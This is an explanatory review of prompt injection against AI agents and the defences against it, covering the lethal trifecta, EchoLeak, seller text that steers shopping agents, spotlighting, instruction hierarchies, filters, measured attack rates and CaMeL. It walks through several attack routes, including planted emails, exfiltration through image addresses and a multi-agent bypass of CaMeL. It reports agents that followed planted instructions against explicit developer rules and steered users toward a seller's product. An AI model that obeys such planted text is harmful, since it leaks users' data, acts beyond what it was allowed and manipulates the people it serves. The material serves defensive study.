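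A second post, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), shows why checking data before it leaves matters. Outside researchers had reported a 2025 attack in which an email about a staff restructuring contained instructions for the assistant to submit an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials. It says that most attacks of this kind now fail because the model refuses, but it doesn't publish a refusal rate.

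When the model doesn't refuse, a safeguard called Safe Url is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then shows the user what it would send, or blocks the request. According to the post, Safe Url covers navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and navigation in deep research. The post doesn't mention text that an agent types into a web form, which may help explain why Atlas still leaked data in most of its SOPBench runs.

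### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick way to tell whether a set of tools puts private data at risk. An attacker can steal data if an agent combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could open private code, read public bug reports filed by anyone, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them.

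Willison lists data-stealing attacks on more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The makers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. In a later comment, Willison says that this route is generally the easiest to remove of the three conditions such an attack needs, and that removing one of them is the only reliable protection. He argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security.

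That works when one company controls the whole product. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers. No single maker can see that one tool reads private files while another can post to the web, so the user has to notice the combination.

### Three tools, added one at a time

An assistant that can read web pages, read the user's email and send email has all three parts of the trifecta. At first sight, web pages supply only the untrusted content, the mailbox only the private data, and sending email only the way out. If that were so, any two of these tools would be safe together.

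But strangers write emails too, and a browsing tool that can open any address can also send data out. The table assumes that the model follows the attacker's instructions, that the app blocks dangerous links and images, and that the browsing and mail tools have no limits.

| Tools | Where an attacker's text can enter | Can the attacker steal the mailbox? | Other possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reading | Web pages | No | False answers, leak of the conversation |
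| Email reading | Emails | No | False summaries |
| Email sending | Only text the user pastes in | No | Unwanted messages, leak of the conversation |
| Web reading and email sending | Web pages | No | Phishing in the user's name, leak of the conversation |
| Web reading and email reading | Web pages, emails | Yes, through page requests | False summaries |
| Email reading and email sending | Emails | Yes, through messages | Phishing in the user's name |
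| All three | Web pages, emails | Yes, by either route | All of the above |

Without limits, no pair is completely harmless, and two of the three pairs already allow theft. A developer can make those two much safer by restricting one tool in each:

- **Web reading and email reading:** the browsing tool opens only addresses that are already public. An injected instruction can still spoil a summary, but it can't put the contents of an email into an address.
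- **Email reading and email sending:** the assistant reads only mail from people the user trusts, a limit that Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests for a similar imaginary assistant. A stranger's instruction never reaches the model, unless the stranger has taken over a trusted person's account.

Adding the third tool can undo either restriction. If the first assistant, with its careful browsing tool, gains the ability to send email, an instruction on a web page that could previously only distort a summary can now make the assistant send the mailbox to a stranger. The address check still works, but the data can now leave by email. If the second assistant gains web reading, strangers can reach the model through web pages despite its list of trusted senders.

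Hardy's compiler became unsafe in this way when it gained a permission, though its code hadn't changed. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes how this happens in agents: data that one tool reads becomes part of the request to another, and each call may be permitted on its own. Chu likewise argues that harm in agents comes from the combination of authorised actions, so checking tools one by one isn't enough. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 45 pairs with ten tools to 55 with eleven.

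### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending a single email. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*, mostly from Aim Labs' account.

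The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the model, and Microsoft's injection filter did not flag it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and put it in the same context as the company's internal documents, and the model followed the attacker's instructions.

Copilot's answer then included an image whose address contained private data. The app was supposed to load images only from approved addresses, but the request went through a Microsoft service on the approved list, which passed it on to the attacker's server. OpenAI's objection to lists of trusted sites applies here too, because the approved service was genuine but not the request's final destination.

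Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* says the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

Both accounts call the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click a link. It worked only if the victim used Copilot in a way that made it retrieve the email, but many employees would have done that on a normal day.

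Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. Only researchers are known to have used it, and Rehberger had already extracted data from ChatGPT's macOS app in 2024. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct a chatbot to a malicious page or file, or tightly limited what could leak, and that EchoLeak did neither. Aim sells a guardrail against this class of flaw, so it had a commercial reason to present EchoLeak as new.

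Customers could already configure Copilot to ignore email from outside the company. That would have kept the attacker's message out, but Copilot then couldn't have helped with email from clients and suppliers.

### Harm that needs no outward channel

The trifecta explains EchoLeak and most of the thefts in Willison's list, but it doesn't cover an agent that can delete files but can't communicate with anyone. Unit 42 found a web page with a hidden command to erase a computer's files, which would work without any private data leaving the machine. A log assistant with no outside connection would also pass the trifecta test, yet planted text could still make it describe an attack as harmless.

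Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft and that other risks can be worse. He welcomed Meta's rule for combining permissions because it also includes the power to change something. But in an addition to the article, he objects that untrusted input combined with that power can do harm even when the agent has no private data. Meta itself says that following its rule won't prevent less severe outcomes, such as misinformation in an answer.

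False or slanted answers can matter a lot when an assistant helps someone choose what to buy. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a seller could steer such an assistant using only the text about its own product. The paper studied proactive agents, which offer suggestions and next steps without being asked each time. The seller couldn't see the user's data, change the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions.

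The seller's text contained up to three requests for the agent: keep the focus on the item for sale, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with using it. The seller didn't need to know anything about the user, because the agent filled in the personal details. The agent could therefore use the user's notes and preferences to make a recommendation that served the seller, and none of that information had to leave the application.

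The agent ran on GPT-5, and six language models played the users. Each model chose among three options in 144 scenarios per condition. The table shows how often they chose the seller's product, averaged over the six.

| Agent system | Neutral product text | Text with all three instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| PARE (the agent can look up the user's notes) | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL (the agent first decides whether to step in) | 15.9% | 62.8% |
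| ProPerSim (the system retrieves the user's memories) | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Connecting the product to the user's needs mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the product's share rose from 11.8% to 43.8% when the product was kept in focus, and to 79.9% when it was connected to the user's needs. Offering help without that connection gave only 34.0%. In a separate test, simulated users saw 43 saved proposals in several versions. Versions with a correct personal connection persuaded them 90.7% of the time and averaged 338 words, while versions without one persuaded them 60.5% of the time, even at 970 words. Proposals that described the wrong configuration always failed.

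The largest gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. With neutral text, the agent in PARE almost never connected the seller's product to the user's notes, so the comparison is partly between a personal pitch and an impersonal one. In ProPerSim, where the agent already had this information, the instruction to make the connection added only 4.9 percentage points.

The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, and simulated users chose it less often when its quality and price were poor. Some still chose it, and those are the cases where a real customer would lose most. Asking the user to confirm a purchase, the usual safeguard for an agent's actions, offers little protection here because the seller is trying to get the user to say yes.

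The researchers also tried 25 longer conversations about commitments such as attending an event or taking on unpaid work. With GPT-5 in both roles, full agreement rose from two conversations (8%) to six (24%) with the planted text. After the user resisted, 31.3% of the agent's immediate replies still supported the outside party's goal, compared with 20.8% without the planted text. The users were simulated, so these figures don't predict how often people would give in. The researchers also didn't try to make the planted text as effective as possible.

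## Training models and filtering their inputs

The seller's product text worked in those tests because the agent's model followed it. Developers can make that less likely by marking outside text as data, training the model to give such text less authority, or running an injection filter. They often combine these defences, which aim to lower the attack success rate but don't limit the tools and data available to the model when an attack succeeds.

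### Marking outside text as data

The program around the model knows which text it fetched from outside, so it can mark that text before adding it to the context. Microsoft calls this spotlighting and describes three versions:

- **Delimiting:** the program puts a marker before and after the outside text, and the developer instructions tell the model not to obey anything in between. The marker is random, so an attacker can't write a false ending in advance.
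- **Datamarking:** the program inserts a special character throughout the text, for example in place of every space. Even a sentence from the middle of a page then looks different from the user's own words.
- **Encoding:** the program converts the text into a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

With datamarking, the shopping assistant would receive the kettle maker's request with an unusual character between the words, along with an instruction from its developer never to treat text marked this way as a command.

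Hines and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that spotlighting cut the attack success rate on OpenAI's GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%. Microsoft still uses it, along with carefully written developer instructions and a filter called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

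Marking is easy to adopt because it does not require retraining the model. It makes the context somewhat longer, and encoding suits only models that decode reliably, since a weaker model may misread the page it is supposed to summarise. The instruction to ignore commands can also interfere when a user wants the assistant to follow a recipe or do what a colleague's email asks.

The main weakness is that the model can still ignore the mark. For example, the tags Pandey and Bhujang put around log fields reduced failures only from 26.6% to 17.3%.

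The security company Reco found a similar failure in a much newer model, Claude Fable 5, which it tested as a sales assistant on Salesforce's Agentforce. The developer instructions told the model to treat customer records as passive data, never to follow instructions in them, and to flag any it found. Reco planted a note in one record that posed as internal guidance and asked for information about deals with an unrelated company. The model ran the query and told the user it was checking for an existing deal so that they wouldn't interfere with it. This is a single case from a company that sells security products, and the query itself sent nothing to an outsider, but the model followed the planted instruction even though the developer had clearly told it not to.

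### Training models to rank instructions by source

A developer can also change the model itself, so that it gives less weight to instructions from less trusted sources. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the basic method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024):

1. The researchers rank the sources of text. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then the results of tools.
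2. They create examples in which lower-ranked text contains an instruction. If the instruction fits what the higher-ranked text asks for, the model answer follows it. If the two conflict, the model answer carries on as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there.
3. They train the model on these examples, which adjusts its parameters to make such answers more likely.
4. They test it on kinds of attack that the training left out, to see whether it has learned something more general.

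For web pages and other tool results, the researchers used a simpler rule and trained the model to ignore every instruction in them. This avoids having to decide which instructions are reasonable, but it doesn't suit an agent that a user has asked to follow the installation guide on a website.

The effectiveness of training depends on the example attacks used, so OpenAI later automated the search for new ones. Its December 2025 post on Atlas describes an attacker model that writes an injection, sends it to a simulator, and gets back a record of the browsing agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the text. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack works, and trains the agent to resist the attacks it finds. In one such attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a letter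 of resignation instead.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI has to keep running it because each new model may have new weaknesses.

Training costs more than marking, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually has to accept the training it came with. Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks, as Wallace and colleagues found theirs sometimes did.

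Even a model that had learned the ranking perfectly could be misled, because the ranking depends on where text appears in the context, and an attacker can sometimes get text into a trusted place. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied put a company's instruction in the box where users type questions. Text saved to persistent memory can later appear to be the user's preference. In both cases, a model that followed its training correctly would give the text a high rank.

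The ranking also helps little when the instructions don't conflict. A developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to find a fix, and the false Sentry report supplied one.

### Filtering text before and after the model

The classifier in an injection filter is often a smaller language model, which estimates whether a text contains an injected instruction. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, built simple filters in a way that shows how the method works:

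1. They collected prompts from HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which people tried to make models print a set phrase, and labelled all of them malicious.
2. They took ordinary sentences from a reading-comprehension collection based on Wikipedia and labelled them harmless.
3. They replaced the contest's target word with random letters and digits, so that a filter couldn't succeed just by looking for that word.
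4. They combined equal numbers of malicious and harmless texts, trained four kinds of classifier on 80% of them, and kept the rest for testing.

Words such as "ignore" and "instructions" were among the most common in the malicious texts, while the harmless sentences mostly stated facts. A filter could therefore do well on this collection by learning to tell orders from statements, but that would work poorly on an inbox full of colleagues' requests. The researchers also left out the contest's hardest levels, where few attempts had worked, and removed non-English characters.

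Commercial filters are trained on far more data, but they can have the same kind of gap. The ones Shah tested recognised planted commands presented alone but missed nearly all of them inside log entries.

A filter adds time and expense to every page it checks. It also raises false alarms, which can far outnumber the real ones because injections are so rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 web pages in every million. A filter that caught all 8 but wrongly flagged one ordinary page in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million pages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The true share of malicious pages is higher than 8 in a million, and much higher for some subjects, but a product that interrupted its user at every alarm would still soon become annoying. Making the filter less sensitive reduces the interruptions but lets more attacks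 through.

Some products filter at two points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document reporting the developer's tests of the new model, describes a check that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. Claude Code's default mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. According to Anthropic, an attack has to defeat both layers independently.

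Two layers are better than a single filter, but how much better depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If each missed 5% of attacks independently of the other, only 0.25% would get past both. An instruction that looks like a normal part of the task might get past both for the same reason, and then the second layer would add little.

### What the laboratories measured

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the main outside test was a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan is a security company that runs public contests in which people attack AI models. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover coding, using tools, and controlling a computer through its screen. The attacks try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data,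 deleting files or making a payment.

Contestants wrote the attacks but never attacked Fable 5.1 itself. Gray Swan chose 1,804 of their successful attacks, favouring those that worked on several models, and tried them on new models. The table shows the chance that at least one attack works within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
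| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection were off, so a product that uses them might do better. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology and hacking were on, and when one of these blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of its coding runs. The switch apparently didn't distort the result, since attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself, though five successes give little basis for fine comparisons.

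Fable 5.1 was also more vulnerable than its overall average when it controlled a computer through its screen. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 4.1% of these cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in the other tool-use scenarios.

Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked directly, because attacks tailored to one model make it look worse than the rest. This makes the comparison fairer, but the figures then measure how well a model resists attacks written for other models. An attacker who spent a week targeting Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

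The benchmark also changes, so two figures reported under its name may not be comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan's figure for the same model and number of attempts was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic's report had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and external tests had begun to include the switch to an older model.

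Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every published test of prompt injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as more resistant. But the card warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. In tests of agents, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, so a model that resists prompt injection better doesn't necessarily refuse harmful requests more often.

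### Figures for browsing agents

Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome with an automated attacker that tries and combines many injection techniques known to work. The company compared the model alone with the model behind older and newer safeguards.

In Anthropic's May 2026 results for Opus 4.8, as reported by VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the success rate of attempts to hijack the browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. These figures are for the model with extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before acting. With safeguards on and extended thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. It isn't obvious why extra reasoning should make an agent easier to hijack. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 may see a rate closer to 31.5% unless it adds comparable safeguards.

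Rates like these can count the attempts that succeed or the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker who succeeds in one of every ten attempts in every scenario has a rate of 10% by attempts and can reach 100% by scenarios.

The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists browser use among its tests against adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to what works. The result is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), and scenarios that a company builds for its own tests are not a random sample.

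OpenAI publishes less that is relevant to browsing. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which reports resistance to known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and services such as email. Higher scores are better, the reverse of an attack success rate. OpenAI's post on Atlas gives no success rate for the attacks its automated attacker found. The best available figure for Atlas is still the SOPBench result, a leak in about two-thirds of runs.

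Parker's account of Chrome's protections gives no success rates either. Gray Swan tested a Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in the benchmark it used for Fable 5.1, and attackers succeeded in 9.2% of cases after 15 attempts. That was the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic, and most other non-Anthropic models were between 24% and 53%. These models ran through their makers' public services, which may have included extra safeguards. The test did not cover Chrome or any other finished browser.

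### Why one attempt in a hundred can be too many

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker had a success rate of about 1% against its browser agent. PYMNTS describes this as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attempts aren't independent, and published results show how inaccurate this calculation can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts with strong attacks. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and no safeguards. The table compares the measured rates with those expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The rows come from different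 tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The prediction is too high every time, and the gap widens with more attempts. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in 10 out of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 90. The average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the 10 weak ones and in none of the others, so the result is 10% instead of the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate.

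Defenses against prompt injection can protect most users and still fail in products that resemble a scenario where the model is weak. In a restricted coding environment, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

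Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees why one text failed can write a better one, so the tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. As Anthropic points out in the card for Fable 5.1, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If every assistant that reads it runs on the same model, the thousand attempts may mostly succeed or fail together. Even if the average success rate across texts is 1%, an attacker who can test in private will send only the texts that work.

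### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a new defence with a fixed set of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew about each defence and adapted to it. The defences targeted jailbreaks and prompt injection, and included examples of marking, training and filtering. The attackers used automated search, reinforcement learning and human effort. Their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, as Gadgil and colleagues also note in their review of earlier work. For many of the defences, the original papers had reported rates close to zero.

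Some of these methods need a lot of computing power, or access to a model's internal calculations that an ordinary criminal wouldn't have. Still, a defence that fails this badly probably got much of its original score because the attacks used to test it were weak.

Tests since then have given mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues used an instruction to keep outside text out of one model's memory, but an adaptive attacker largely defeated it. In Canale's tests, repeated attempts wore down Google's smaller model but not Gemini 4. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's results, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

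Models have therefore become harder to attack, even when the attacker adapts. But adaptive attackers vary widely in strength. The one Anthropic described for Claude for Chrome combines known techniques. OpenAI's learns from the agent's private reasoning, and Nasr and colleagues tailored whole methods of attack to a single defence. A low success rate for one of these attackers doesn't guarantee a low rate for the others.

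### Whether better models can solve the problem

OpenAI and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI, writing about Atlas, compared it to scams and social engineering, which are also unlikely ever to disappear. Willison (2025) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who wrote in August 2025: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

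The opposing case rests mainly on falling attack success rates. In Gray Swan's tests, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released about three months later. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in July that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully", and found this more exciting than any of its other scores (Willison, 2026). The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers.

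These positions conflict less than they appear to. David C compares defences with parameterised queries, which give a guarantee against SQL injection. Testing against a finite set of attacks can't provide that guarantee, however few succeed. Supporters of better training could reply that most security doesn't come with guarantees. Companies let employees read email even though some of them sometimes fall for fraudulent messages.

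That reply has some merit, but a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, while millions of people may use the same model. A text that reliably misleads the model can be used against all of them until the developer finds out and changes something. Falling success rates make such a text harder and more expensive to find, which may be enough to deter an attacker after small sums. They are less reassuring when a single successful attack could empty a company's accounts.

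Changing how a model represents text might help it separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent each piece of data, so the same word is represented differently in a document than in an instruction. The modified models were better at keeping the two apart, even without special safety training. But they still learned from examples how to use the difference, so the method is closer to a very thorough form of marking than to a parameterised query.

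Some attacks would remain even if a model never confused data with instructions. If a stranger's false error report matches a genuine one word for word, the agent needs reliable information about who sent it, or a limit on what it can do with reports from unknown senders.

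## Limiting what a misled model can do

Training and filters make a model less likely to follow planted text. Other defences assume that the model will sometimes follow it anyway, and limit what the model can then do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the aim that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

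### Fewer permissions and checks on actions

Least privilege is easiest to apply when a task's needs are clear in advance. An assistant asked what its user is doing in July needs to read that month of the calendar, but it doesn't need to change the calendar or open the mailbox. In *AC4A* (2026), a proposed permission system, the user can type a request to grant calendar access for July, and the system turns it into a formal permission that the user can review and edit.

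Giving the assistant access to the user's whole account is simpler, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without defining what it is allowed to do there. Some tools can also do more than their names suggest. For example, the standard `find` command can run code on the files it finds, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a purpose-built tool that only searches.

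A read-only mode removes every tool that changes something. This prevents deleted files and unwanted payments, but the model can still give false answers or leak data through page requests like those from Gemini's browsing tool.

These limits work only if software enforces them. Developers often write security rules into the instruction files that coding agents load, but a model may ignore those rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

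Software can also check each action that a model proposes before carrying it out. A rule that allows payments only to saved suppliers blocks a payment to a stranger, no matter how the attacker words the injection. Rules are harder to write for actions that are only sometimes right. The user may have asked for an email to a new address, or an attacker may have requested it through a web page, and the tool call looks the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the software has to track where the address came from.

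### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, tracks where values come from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines two earlier ideas. One is the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a model with tools never reads untrusted text and a second model, without tools, reads it instead. The other is information-flow tracking, in which software labels data and passes the labels on to anything derived from it.

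Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a summary of some meeting notes to whoever chaired the meeting. Outsiders can edit the notes, and one of them has planted an instruction to send the user's private files to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the notes, find the chair's address, write a summary, send the email.
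2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them as a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The program calls a second model to extract the address and write the summary. The planted instruction can mislead this model, but the model has no tools, so it can only return a wrong address or a bad summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its provenance and with who may read it. If the program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both.
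5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that examines the labels. A policy could refuse to send the summary to anybody who isn't allowed to read the notes.

The planted instruction can't make the assistant fetch the private files, because the program has no step that fetches them. It might replace the chair's address with the stranger's, but the policy would then block the email.

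SOPGuard relies on a language model to track provenance, but CaMeL uses its interpreter, so an attacker can't remove a label through prompt injection. The labels stay with each value, much as permission does in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

### What CaMeL costs

The usual test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks set in an office workspace, Slack, banking and travel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

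Later tests confirm the security result but show much larger drawbacks. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 63.5% without CaMeL. It also used more than seven times as many tokens.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and CaMeL depends on the planning model's ability to write a correct program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models, some of them newer, in teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL on every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

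Most failures happened because the program was fixed before anyone had seen the data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that its planner anticipated. In several cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or dates, and the program continued with it. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers need to document the format once for every tool.

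Peters-Gill and colleagues turned CaMeL's policies off, so their figures cover only the separation of plan and data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that enabling the policies halves the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completes in AgentDojo.

The benefit also varies with the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. These attacks were fixed, however, and attackers who adapt do better, so the result doesn't show that a strong model can do without CaMeL.

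### What still gets past CaMeL

CaMeL can't guarantee that a summary is true. If the planted text in the meeting notes had included a made-up decision, the second model might have put it in the summary. The policy would have allowed the email, because the summary came from the notes and the chair was allowed to read them. CaMeL also treats everything in the user's request as trusted, including text the user pasted from a website or text filled in by a "Summarize with AI" button.

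Planted text can influence a plan that contains a choice. For example, a program might send one message if a meeting is going ahead and another if somebody has cancelled it. A false cancellation notice would make the program send the second message, but couldn't make it send one that isn't in the plan. Researchers call this branch steering. It matters especially for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their plans need branches for whatever might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and adds a check that stops the task if it finds signs of manipulation in what the second model reports from the screen.

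CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal private information by skipping a step, which CaMeL misses because it labels only the steps a program carries out. An outsider doesn't write the program, so they could probably exploit this gap only if the program happened to have the right form. CaMeL may also rerun a program that failed. Whether a policy blocked the earlier attempt can depend on private data, so repeated attempts could reveal that data bit by bit.

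CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python make strong guarantees difficult. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted data can't influence protected results except where a program explicitly permits it. Their agent, whose checks were always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

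A larger gap appears when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, built a team of three agents on GPT-5.2 and ran CaMeL on each. They asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which handles messages. That agent treated the request as its user's instruction, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

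This resembles the attack in which Sentry's Seer passed a planted fix to a coding agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, such an attack is possible in any team of this kind with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the next planner reads, and a set of labelled values, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in their tests, but it lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

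### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent safe with today's models. They suggest building agents for particular jobs and describe six patterns that restrict what such an agent can do. CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't read the results of its actions, and can choose only from a fixed list | Mislead the choice, if the attacker's text is in the request |
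| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't change the list of planned actions | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't affect how others are read, and returns only a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read untrusted text | Change the values that the second model returns |
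| Code, then execute | Untrusted text can't change the program | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's request can't influence the final answer, because the program removes it first | Influence the earlier steps |

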